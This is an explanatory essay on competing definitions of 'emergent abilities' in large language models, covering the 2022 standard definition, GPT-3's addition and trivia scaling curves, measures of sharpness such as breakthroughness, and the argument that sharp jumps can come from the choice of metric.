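# Definitions of Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models

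## What does it mean to say that an ability of a language model emerged?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Some abilities, like adding three-digit numbers, seem to be missing from small models and present in large ones, and researchers call these abilities emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the most widely used definition, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Other writers reserve the word for abilities that appear abruptly, that nobody foresaw, or that nobody trained for. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) surveyed the literature in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and found no consensus on what the term means. Researchers use "ability" and "capability" interchangeably for what a model can do, which in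 practice they infer from its score on a task.

### Training, scale and loss

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers don't enter facts or rules of grammar by hand. In an explainer on emergence, CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it produces its results.

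Pretraining loss measures how well the prediction goes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, does the same for every other token in the text, and averages:

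$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. A probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 and a probability of 1 adds nothing, so a lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^L$ and carries the same information.

Scale is the size of the training effort. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or training compute, which is the total number of elementary arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, learned from 300 billion tokens, and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly thirty times the training compute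 of GPT-3. Kumar and Manning (2025) use this threshold in their forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

Loss falls with unusual regularity as scale increases. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this decline. It is usually a power law, under which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, extended an earlier power law by two more orders of magnitude of compute and found only slight departures from it.

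Developers still track loss closely. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a common measure across companies. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss on OpenAI's test data had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. However, their graph plots loss against release date, while a scaling curve plots each model's loss against its scale. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

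### Tests and scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a single loss value does not show whether a model can add. To test that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmark results in the emergence literature come from few-shot prompting, which became popular with GPT-3. The tester puts some solved examples into the model's input, typically between 10 and 100, and then adds a new problem of the same kind. The model's parameters do not change, so it can learn from the examples only while processing them.

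A raw score means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, each with five options, so the chance level was 20%. On a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the chance level is about 33%, and every model smaller than the full GPT-3 scored almost exactly that. A score of 33% is no evidence of ability on that test, but it would be evidence of a real though unreliable ability on open-ended addition problems, where a random guess is almost never right.

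The metric, the rule that turns answers into a score, matters just as much. Exact match gives full credit for a completely correct answer and none otherwise, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish. Metrics like this are called threshold metrics. Other metrics give partial credit. Token edit distance, for example, counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the right one.

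Chance also affects when a model acquires an ability. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the initial values of the parameters and the order of the data. In the experiments of *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models with different initial values acquired the same capabilities, such as copying a string, at different points in training. Because large runs are expensive, a scaling curve usually shows only one run per size, and another seed might have produced a higher or lower result.

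### A smooth curve and a flat one

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained on the same amount of text. Two of their tests show the contrast that started the discussion of emergent abilities. One was TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up. In the other, the models had to add two numbers below 1,000, and only the exact answer counted. The models saw 64 solved examples for the trivia questions and 50 for the sums.

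| Parameters | TriviaQA, % correct | Three-digit addition, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 80.4 |

The trivia scores rise steadily with model size, with each model scoring roughly 6 to 14 percentage points above the one before. The addition scores stay near zero for the first six models, rise slightly at the seventh and sharply at the eighth. The two columns plainly differ in shape, although the spacing of the models exaggerates the difference somewhat. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is about two or three times the size of the one before, but the last is more than thirteen times the size of the seventh, and these data don't show how steeply the scores rose in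 between.

The flat curve attracted attention because the loss of these same models had fallen smoothly. Brown and colleagues had reason to expect task scores to follow, since loss correlates well with performance on many tasks, and they did find fairly smooth improvement on most of their tests, but not on addition. Someone who had seen only the six smallest models could have estimated about how much better a bigger one would predict text, but would have had no hint that it would also be able to add. Neubig (2026) makes the general point in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* that scaling laws for loss predict how much a model improves with more compute, but not which skills it acquires or in what order.

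Learning arithmetic is harmless, but other abilities could be dangerous. CSET gives the example of models that become able, at some scale, to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be much harder to prepare for if it happened without warning than if the skill had improved visibly. Skills remain hard to predict from loss. When OpenAI released its loss figures in 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The order in which skills appear may be easier to predict than their timing. Neubig found that, across four families of fairly small models, simple tasks reached a fixed accuracy in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models.

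### How the word came into machine learning

Philosophers and physicists used the term "emergence" long before anyone applied it to computers. Machine-learning papers usually cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" as the precursor to their use of it. Berti and colleagues date the concept's arrival in neural networks to a 1982 paper by John Hopfield, also a physicist, which showed that a network of many simple, identical units could work as a memory. Each stored item corresponds to a stable state of the network, and a network started from a fragment of an item settles into the whole item. No single unit contains the memory, so recall is a property of the network as a whole, just as magnetism is a property of a lump of iron rather than of one atom in it.

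On this older understanding, everything a language model can do is emergent. CSET accepts this because designers of neural networks specify only a simple structure and a training algorithm. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford used the word similarly in their 2021 report on foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. They called behaviour emergent when training induced it without anyone having built it in.

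The meaning of emergence shifted in 2022. Hopfield had compared a network with its own units, so an ability could be emergent in his sense even if every smaller model also had it. The papers of 2022 instead compared a network with a smaller network. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defined emergence in a blog post as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". Deep Ganguli and colleagues contrasted the predictable fall of loss with the unpredictable performance of models on particular tasks. BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, introduced a measure called breakthroughness to identify scaling curves that stay flat and then jump. Wei and colleagues then gathered dozens of examples under the definition that most papers have cited since.

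In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell called for a return to the stricter notion of emergence used in the study of complex systems in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). Physicists do not all agree on that notion. In *Emergence* (2025), McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and holds that nobody has shown unpredictability or discontinuity to be necessary or sufficient for emergence.

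### Six senses of the word

In writing about language models, "emergent" now has at least six meanings.

- Present only at scale: small models lack the ability and large models have it.
- Sudden: the ability goes from absent to present within a narrow range of scale or training time.
- Unpredicted: nobody could have forecast the ability from the results of smaller models.
- Not trained for: the ability developed as a by-product of learning to predict text, without anyone having made it a goal of training.
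- Phase transition: the ability appears when scale passes a critical value at which the behaviour of the whole system changes in kind, much as water changes when it freezes.
- Internal reorganisation: the network has formed a small set of internal variables that suffices to explain and predict the behaviour, so that one can ignore the individual parameters.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Wei and colleagues state only the first as their definition, but their paper also contains remarks that support the next four, and later authors have added some of those remarks to the definition. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, credits Wei and colleagues with the idea of capabilities that appear "suddenly" past a threshold.

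Two people can agree on the addition scores and still disagree about whether the ability emerged, because they define emergence differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept every figure in the table, as well as a finding from the 2023 critique, as CSET reports it, that performance rises smoothly with scale when one measures how well the models predict each digit of the answer instead of marking the whole sum right or wrong. Ana defines emergence as presence at scale. She says the ability emerged because six models get fewer than one sum in a hundred right and the largest gets four in five. Ben thinks an emergent ability has to appear suddenly under any sensible way of scoring it, so he denies that anything emerged, because the digit-by-digit curve has no jump. Testing more models with more seeds might not settle their disagreement.

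Ben might well concede if Ana asked instead what the models had been trained for. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 addition problems in their test and found only 17, so memorised answers can account for very little of the score, regardless of how smooth the curve is. Neither Ana nor Ben can tell from test scores, however finely graded, whether the network reorganised itself internally.

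Part of the disagreement disappears if people say what they measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the series of models, the distribution of test problems and the metric as parts of any claim that an ability emerged. Many disputes in this literature are between people who chose these differently without noticing. Ana and Ben made the same choices, but they still disagree about which facts about a scaling curve the word "emerged" should refer to.

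## How does the standard definition of 2022 work?

Ana's definition comes from Wei and colleagues, who surveyed other teams' published results rather than training their own models. According to McKenzie, the paper was cited more than 5,500 times within four years. The definition requires only that an ability be "not present in smaller models" and present in larger ones, but the paper adds a claim about prediction and a description of a curve.

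### A definition, an inference and a picture

The claim about prediction is that, because small models lack an emergent ability, nobody could have predicted it by simply extrapolating from them. The description of the scaling curve is that scores stay near chance until scale reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance. One can accept the definition without accepting either the claim or the description, but Berti and colleagues quote all of this as one definition, and credit it with adding unpredictability and the size of the increase to older notions of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes another 2022 text by Wei, which calls a task emergent only when performance on it "unpredictably surges".

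The claim holds for forecasts that extrapolate task scores. Anyone who extended the flat line of GPT-3's first six addition scores would have missed the later rise. But a forecaster could extrapolate the loss instead. On six emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling while the scores were still near chance. They could not use this to predict when the scores would rise, but that failure reflects their methods and does not follow from the definition.

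An ability can meet the definition without its curve showing a threshold. If it improved gradually from nothing to mediocrity over a thousandfold increase in scale, it would still be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. An ability can also improve suddenly without meeting the definition, because smaller models already had it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give the example of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude, but the 68-billion-parameter model could already solve some problems.

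One can write the definition and the curve together as a formula. Take a series of models ordered by scale $s$, let $a(s)$ be the score of the model at scale $s$, and let $c$ be the chance level. The ability emerges at scale $s^*$ if

$$a(s) \le c + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } s < s^*, \qquad a(s) \ge c + \delta \ \text{ for every } s \ge s^*$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the margin within which a score still counts as near chance, and $\delta$ is the larger margin at which it counts as well above chance. Wei and colleagues give no value for either. Their definition also doesn't specify which models belong in the series, or whether to order them by parameters, data or compute.

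### Sorting 210 tasks by eye

To find out how common emergence is, two of the authors went through 210 BIG-bench tasks together and put each one in a group. They looked at the scores of GPT-3 and of two families of Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. They judged by the curve, so a task counted as emergent if scores stayed near random up to some scale and then rose substantially above it. The appendix lists every task by name, and counting the names gives these totals:

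| Group | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores rise smoothly with scale | 58 |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Emergent only with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat, because no model beats chance | 45 |
| Other | 40 |

That makes 67 emergent tasks, about a third of the total. The last group contains 27 tasks on which models beat chance but scores did not follow scale, 5 on which larger models did worse, and 8 with too few questions, missing results or some other oddity. The large share of tasks outside the emergent groups supports the authors' argument, in a public discussion of the paper quoted by Havlík, that plenty of abilities fail the definition because they improve smoothly, get worse with scale or never rise above chance.

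Wei and colleagues conceded that the sorting depends on how one interprets "near-random". They published the full list instead of setting a numerical rule, because they thought any rule would involve similar subjective judgement. Both sorters were confident about every task they labelled emergent, but they worked together, so their agreement is weak evidence that a third person would produce the same list. A commenter in the same public discussion asked how to tell an emergent ability from model behaviour that is merely surprising. Under the sorting procedure, the only way to tell is to look at the curve.

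The arithmetic tasks are spread across several groups in the list. Five versions of "simple arithmetic" are in the smooth group, "modified arithmetic" is emergent, and "multistep arithmetic" is flat. A task called just "arithmetic" is in the last group, with a note that it emerged at 1 billion parameters and therefore fitted none of the other categories. So the list doesn't show whether arithmetic is an emergent ability, because each scaling curve describes a particular test, and two tests of what sounds like the same skill can have very different curves. The 67 emergent tasks also can't be counted as 67 emergent abilities, since three of the tasks that emerged with PaLM, for example, are about metaphors.

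The paper classifies TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models answer questions truthfully, in two different ways. The main table lists it as emergent because models in DeepMind's Gopher family beat chance only at the largest size. The appendix lists the BIG-bench task of the same name among tasks on which performance is unrelated to scale.

### When did GPT-3 learn to add?

GPT-3's three largest models scored 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% on three-digit addition, in order of increasing size. Three papers agree on these scores but differ on where the ability emerges. In their main table, Wei and colleagues put it at the model with 13 billion parameters, which took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Krakauer and colleagues describe that model as only slightly better than the next smaller one, and place the sudden improvement at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues say that GPT-3's arithmetic undergoes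 a sharp transition somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, depending on the operation and the number of digits.

The answer depends on the score required for the ability to count as present, and on the prompt. When OpenAI ran the same test with one solved example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model did better (15.4%) and the largest model did worse (65.5%). The table shows the smallest GPT-3 model that reaches each cut-off score.

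| Score that counts as "present" | With 50 solved examples | With 1 solved example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 5% | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| 10% | 175 billion | 13 billion |
| 50% | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| 90% | none | none |

With 50 examples, raising the cut-off from 0.5% to 10% accuracy increases the training compute at which addition emerges by a factor of about 130. Wei and colleagues seem to have used a cut-off below 10%, because they report that four- and five-digit addition emerges with the 175-billion-parameter model, which solved only 9 to 10% of the five-digit problems.

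Some judgement about what cut-off marks a real ability is unavoidable, because beating chance by a little is poor evidence that a model can add. A program that always answered 999, the most common sum of two numbers below 1,000, would get about two of the 2,000 problems in OpenAI's test right. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 right, which is clearly better, but OpenAI found 17 of the test problems in the training data, and those could account for nearly all of its correct answers.

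Many of the thresholds in the paper's table are also less exact than they look. The Gopher family had no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues report that the small Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with a chance level of 25%, and the largest scored 60%. An entry of 280 billion in the table means only that the largest model succeeded where the next largest failed. The threshold could lie anywhere between those two sizes, and training compute grows more than fortyfold over that range.

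### Techniques that only help large models

Wei and colleagues extend the definition from tasks to techniques. A technique counts as an emergent ability if it is useless or harmful in small models and starts to help once models are large enough.

The best-known example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is chain-of-thought prompting. Suppose the problem is how many eggs are left when someone buys four boxes of six and breaks five. An ordinary prompt includes similar problems with only their final answers. A chain-of-thought prompt also includes the working (4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 5 = 19), which leads the model to write out its own working before it answers a new problem. With LaMDA, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only at about 10²³ training FLOP (68 billion parameters) and above.

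Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, showed a similar pattern. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at tasks they had not seen, but improved a model with 68 billion. Other techniques have very different thresholds. In one experiment, training models to write the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition on a "scratchpad" began to help at 40 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of GPT-3.

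The paper presents emergence for techniques as the same idea as emergence for tasks, but it measures something different. Researchers compare a task score with the chance level, whereas for a technique they compare the same model's scores with and without it and look for the scale at which the difference becomes positive. Zero is a natural cut-off for that difference, so nobody has to decide what "near-random" means. Techniques also complicate the claim that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails word problems under an ordinary prompt may solve some of them when it writes out its working, so "not present" can only mean not present under the prompts that somebody tried.

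### Word in Context

The paper's most striking case is a benchmark called Word in Context. The model reads two sentences that share a word, such as "bank", and has to judge whether the word has the same meaning in both. Random guessing scores 50%, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4%. Its developers tried several ways of phrasing the question and none worked well. (GPT-3 did reach about 55% on the questions used for development, but this gain disappeared on the held-out test.)

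GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. GPT-3 reads text from left to right and learns by predicting what comes next, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model trained with nearly twice the compute of GPT-3, also stayed at chance. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, trained with about eight times the compute of GPT-3, then beat chance without the suggested change in design.

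The comparison between PaLM models is better evidence for an effect of scale than most entries in the table. Wei and colleagues report a significant jump between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Both were trained on 780 billion tokens, so a larger or better collection of text cannot explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the larger number of parameters, the additional training compute, and chance variation between two single training runs.

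A task's label can also change. Before PaLM, the curve for Word in Context was flat, so the sorting procedure would have put it with the 45 tasks that no model could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls those 45 tasks candidates for future emergence. They include Python programming challenges, and today's models routinely solve such problems.

### Smaller and larger than what?

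For 14 of the 42 tasks that emerged with PaLM, the order of the models seems to be the wrong way round. PaLM 62B, the middle-sized version, beat chance on all 14, among them puzzles in linguistics, reading comprehension from a graduate entrance exam and questions in Persian. The largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near chance on every one. Wei and colleagues list the size of each model in an appendix:

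| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA 137B | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |

When the three models are ranked by parameters or compute, these 14 abilities are present in the smallest, PaLM 62B, and absent in the two larger ones, the opposite of what the definition requires. PaLM 62B and GPT-3 differ in compute by only about 8%, however. PaLM 62B also had the most training data of the three, so the tasks fit the definition when scale is measured that way. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) raise a related problem in *Position* for claims about scale in general: many of the best-known models grew in parameters and training data at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which produced an improvement.

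"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" uses the 14 tasks to argue that scale is not the only thing that unlocks an ability. It suggests that PaLM benefited from more multilingual text and computer code and from a different way of splitting numbers into digits. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because it would cost too much. More generally, the paper says that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", since better data or a better training method could lower it. It also says that it is not meant to claim that any particular scale is required.

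Some thresholds had already fallen by the time the paper appeared. Instruction tuning had seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got a similar effect with 11 billion by using a different architecture. OpenAI trained InstructGPT further using human feedback, and human raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of much larger models. A short extra stage of training with a different objective also produced emergent performance on several BIG-bench tasks.

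The threshold for addition fell much further. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes a model with 300 million parameters that taught itself to add ever longer numbers. It solved sums somewhat longer than those it had seen by writing out its working, then trained on those solutions. It ended up adding 24-digit numbers with 98% accuracy without writing any steps. The model is about one fortieth of the size at which three-digit addition emerged in the 2022 table. The comparison is not quite fair, since this model had practised addition, while GPT-3 had learned from general text and a few examples in the prompt. But it shows that a network doesn't need billions of parameters to add. GPT-3's smaller versions failed at least partly because of how they had learned, and the threshold of 13 billion reflects OpenAI's method of training and testing as much as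 it reflects addition itself.

### What is left of the definition

The definition rules out almost nothing if it covers all possible models. A network with a hundred parameters cannot do anything of interest, so every ability that some language model has is absent in a small enough model and present in a larger one. Tasks on which performance improves smoothly with scale would therefore count as emergent too. GPT-3's smallest version already answered 7% of the trivia questions, but a much smaller one would presumably have answered none.

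Havlík makes the converse objection. If developers had only built very large models, all of which could add, nobody would have seen a small model fail. Nobody could then have called addition emergent under the 2022 definition, even though the ability would have developed in those models in the same way. He concludes that the definition describes how results look on a graph and leaves out the processes inside the network that produce them.

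This objection is serious if "emergent" is supposed to name a property of addition itself, but weaker if it describes a particular series of models. "Word in Context emerged in PaLM between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters" is a definite claim that could have turned out false, and it would have been useful to anyone at Google deciding whether to train the larger model. Whether "Word in Context is an emergent ability" is true depends on the series, the prompt and the cut-off, which the claim does not specify.

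## Must an emergent ability appear sharply?

The 2022 definition doesn't specify how fast an ability has to appear, but many readers treat speed as the essential feature. Ganguli and colleagues wrote of capabilities that appear "abruptly and discontinuously", and compared GPT-3's addition curve to a hockey stick. They thought this was compatible with loss falling smoothly, since any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, and performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, named sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergence. By sharpness they mean a seemingly instantaneous change from absent to present.

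Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a right-or-wrong metric but improves continuously under a finer one. Under the standard definition, it can still count. If the definition requires sharpness, the answer depends on the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines emergent abilities as sudden, then reports that critics dispute the suddenness. This could leave readers unsure whether the critics deny that emergent abilities exist or only that they are sudden.

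### Measuring the shape of a curve

The BIG-bench team proposed two measures of shape, linearity and breakthroughness, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate and use. Put the models in order of scale and let $y_i$ be the score of the $i$-th. Both measures start from the distance between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst:

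$$I(y) = \operatorname{sign}\big(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i\big)\,\big(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\big)$$

They then divide this by the size of a typical step from one model to the next:

$$\text{Linearity} = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}} \qquad \text{Breakthroughness} = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in that the first uses a mean and the second a median. One huge step raises the mean a lot but usually doesn't change the median, so a curve that is flat except for one jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

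Suppose five models score 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.80. The steps between consecutive scores are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.78. The mean of their squares is about 0.152, and its square root is about 0.39, so linearity is 0.80 / 0.39, or about 2.05. The median of the squares is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01, so breakthroughness is 0.80 / 0.01, or 80. If the scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 instead, every step is 0.2 and both measures equal 4. The same calculation can be applied to GPT-3's trivia and addition scores.

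| Scores | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.80 | 2.05 | 80 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA (eight models) | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3, three-digit addition (eight models) | 2.9 | 321 |

Linearity can't exceed the number of steps, so the trivia curve, with 6.7 out of a possible 7, is almost perfectly even. Breakthroughness has no upper limit, and small changes in scores can greatly change high values. The 321 for addition comes from dividing by a median step of 0.25 percentage points, which is five problems in a test of 2,000. If the small models' scores had differed by ten problems from step to step instead, the result would have been about 160. If most of the steps had been exactly zero, it would have been infinite.

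Breakthroughness also doesn't measure whether the ability was absent to begin with. The scores 0.20, 0.21, 0.21, 0.22 and 1.00 give 80 again, although the smallest model already solves a fifth of the problems. The scores 0, 0.78, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.80, where every model but the smallest has the ability, also give 80. The formula contains no chance level, so a high value doesn't show that an ability meets the standard definition.

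A more serious problem is that the formulas use scale only to put the models in order. A step counts the same whether the next model is twice as large or a hundred times as large. If someone trains three more models between the last two in the first example, and they score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, breakthroughness falls from 80 to 4.4, although none of the original models has changed. Adding models can also raise it. With five tiny models added to the evenly rising series, scoring alternately 0.01 and 0, its breakthroughness rises from 4 to 80.

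Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a measure that does use the distances between models. They fit a curve made of several power laws joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks. With a single break, the formula is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where $x$ is scale, $y$ is the performance measure, $d$ is the scale at which the break occurs, $c_1$ is how much the slope changes there (on logarithmic axes), and $f$ is how gradual the change is. The term $(x/d)^{1/f}$ grows from 0.1 to 10 while scale grows by a factor of $100^f$. With $f$ = 0.5 the bend therefore stretches over roughly a tenfold range of scale, and with $f$ = 0.1 over a factor of about 1.6. One still needs models close to the break to estimate $f$, but adding irrelevant tiny models no longer creates sharpness.

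Caballero and colleagues then lose this advantage by applying the word "emergent" to any curve with at least one break, which by their own account includes all the plots in their paper. They also describe extreme cases, such as four-digit addition, that have a large change of slope and a small $f$. That description is closer to what most people mean by sharp.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

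All of these measures are calculated from the scores, but the choice of metric can greatly change the shape of the curve. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{20}$.

| Chance that a token is right ($p$) | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance that the whole answer is right ($p^{20}$) |
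|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 35.8% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 66.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 81.8% |

A model that gets four out of five tokens right still looks almost unable to do the task when scored by exact match, so much of its progress happens before the score rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues build their argument on this calculation. They assume that the loss per token on the answer, $\ell$, falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. Because the probability of the right token is $e^{-\ell}$, an answer of $k$ tokens has

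$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha} \ (\alpha<0), \qquad \text{exact match} \approx e^{-k\,\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{wrong tokens} \approx k\left(1-e^{-\ell(N)}\right)$$

The number of wrong tokens falls gently as the loss falls, while exact match stays near zero for a long time and then climbs.

They acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a digit may get several digits wrong. In the extreme case, where all the tokens of an answer are right or wrong together, exact-match accuracy is just $p$, with no compounding.

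The formula also only partly explains how steep the rise is. For exact match to go from 10% to 90%, $k\ell$ has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22, however long the answer is. On the usual logarithmic axis, a longer answer therefore moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper. The steepness depends on how fast the loss on that particular answer falls. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums went from 8.4% to 80.4% between the two largest models. According to the formula, the loss on the answers would have had to fall about elevenfold while the number of parameters grew thirteenfold. The loss on ordinary text fell far less. This check is rough because it treats every sum as equally hard, but it shows that smooth loss on text in general is not enough to support the argument. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides by Stanford's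 ReFORM Reading Group, makes the similar point that the whole discussion requires an underlying scaling law.

### Does sharpness belong to the ability or to the metric?

Schaeffer and colleagues supplemented the formula with a test of four GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Exact match scoring showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance.

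They also generated more test problems. A test can't detect success rates much below one divided by the number of problems, so a model that solves one problem in 10,000 will probably score zero on a test of 500. With more problems, every model scored above chance, even under exact match. So some of the abilities that the standard definition would count as absent were present at a very low level.

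They then looked across BIG-bench, using a formula identical to breakthroughness, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Because they thought a high value only suggests emergence, they also checked a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. More than 92% of its entries involved either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92% would be more informative alongside a figure for how often BIG-bench uses these two metrics overall. Google's LaMDA models provide more direct evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

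Finally, they produced jumps on purpose by changing the metric. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off. For some cut-offs, the share of images reconstructed rose with size in a curve that looked just like the published examples of emergence. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

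Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that emergent abilities "may be creations of the researcher's choices", which can be read as a claim about definitions. The sentence "GPT-3's addition improved sharply" is incomplete without a metric, because whether an improvement is sharp depends on how the ability is scored. Calling the ability itself sharp then requires a jump under every reasonable metric, which they say one should expect if emergent abilities are real. Ben had the same test in mind when he wanted a jump under any sensible way of scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they don't rule out that an ability could pass this test.

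### Jumps that remain under finer metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, they rescored models' written answers on three BIG-bench tasks using several metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and word sequences in an answer with those in a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit doesn't make a metric smooth. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE drop steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because the answer contains no four-word sequence to match. The reply is convincing for these two metrics, since a curve can jump under BLEU for the same reason that it jumps under exact match.

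The loss on the correct answers is harder to dismiss. It began to fall before the scores improved, as the metric argument predicts, but on the same kind of task Wei and colleagues also found an "elbow", a bend in the loss curve at the scale where the scores began to rise sharply. The size of the bend varies by task. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei describes the loss curve for modified arithmetic as only slightly smoother than the score curve, and the one for transliterating the phonetic alphabet as having a large kink.

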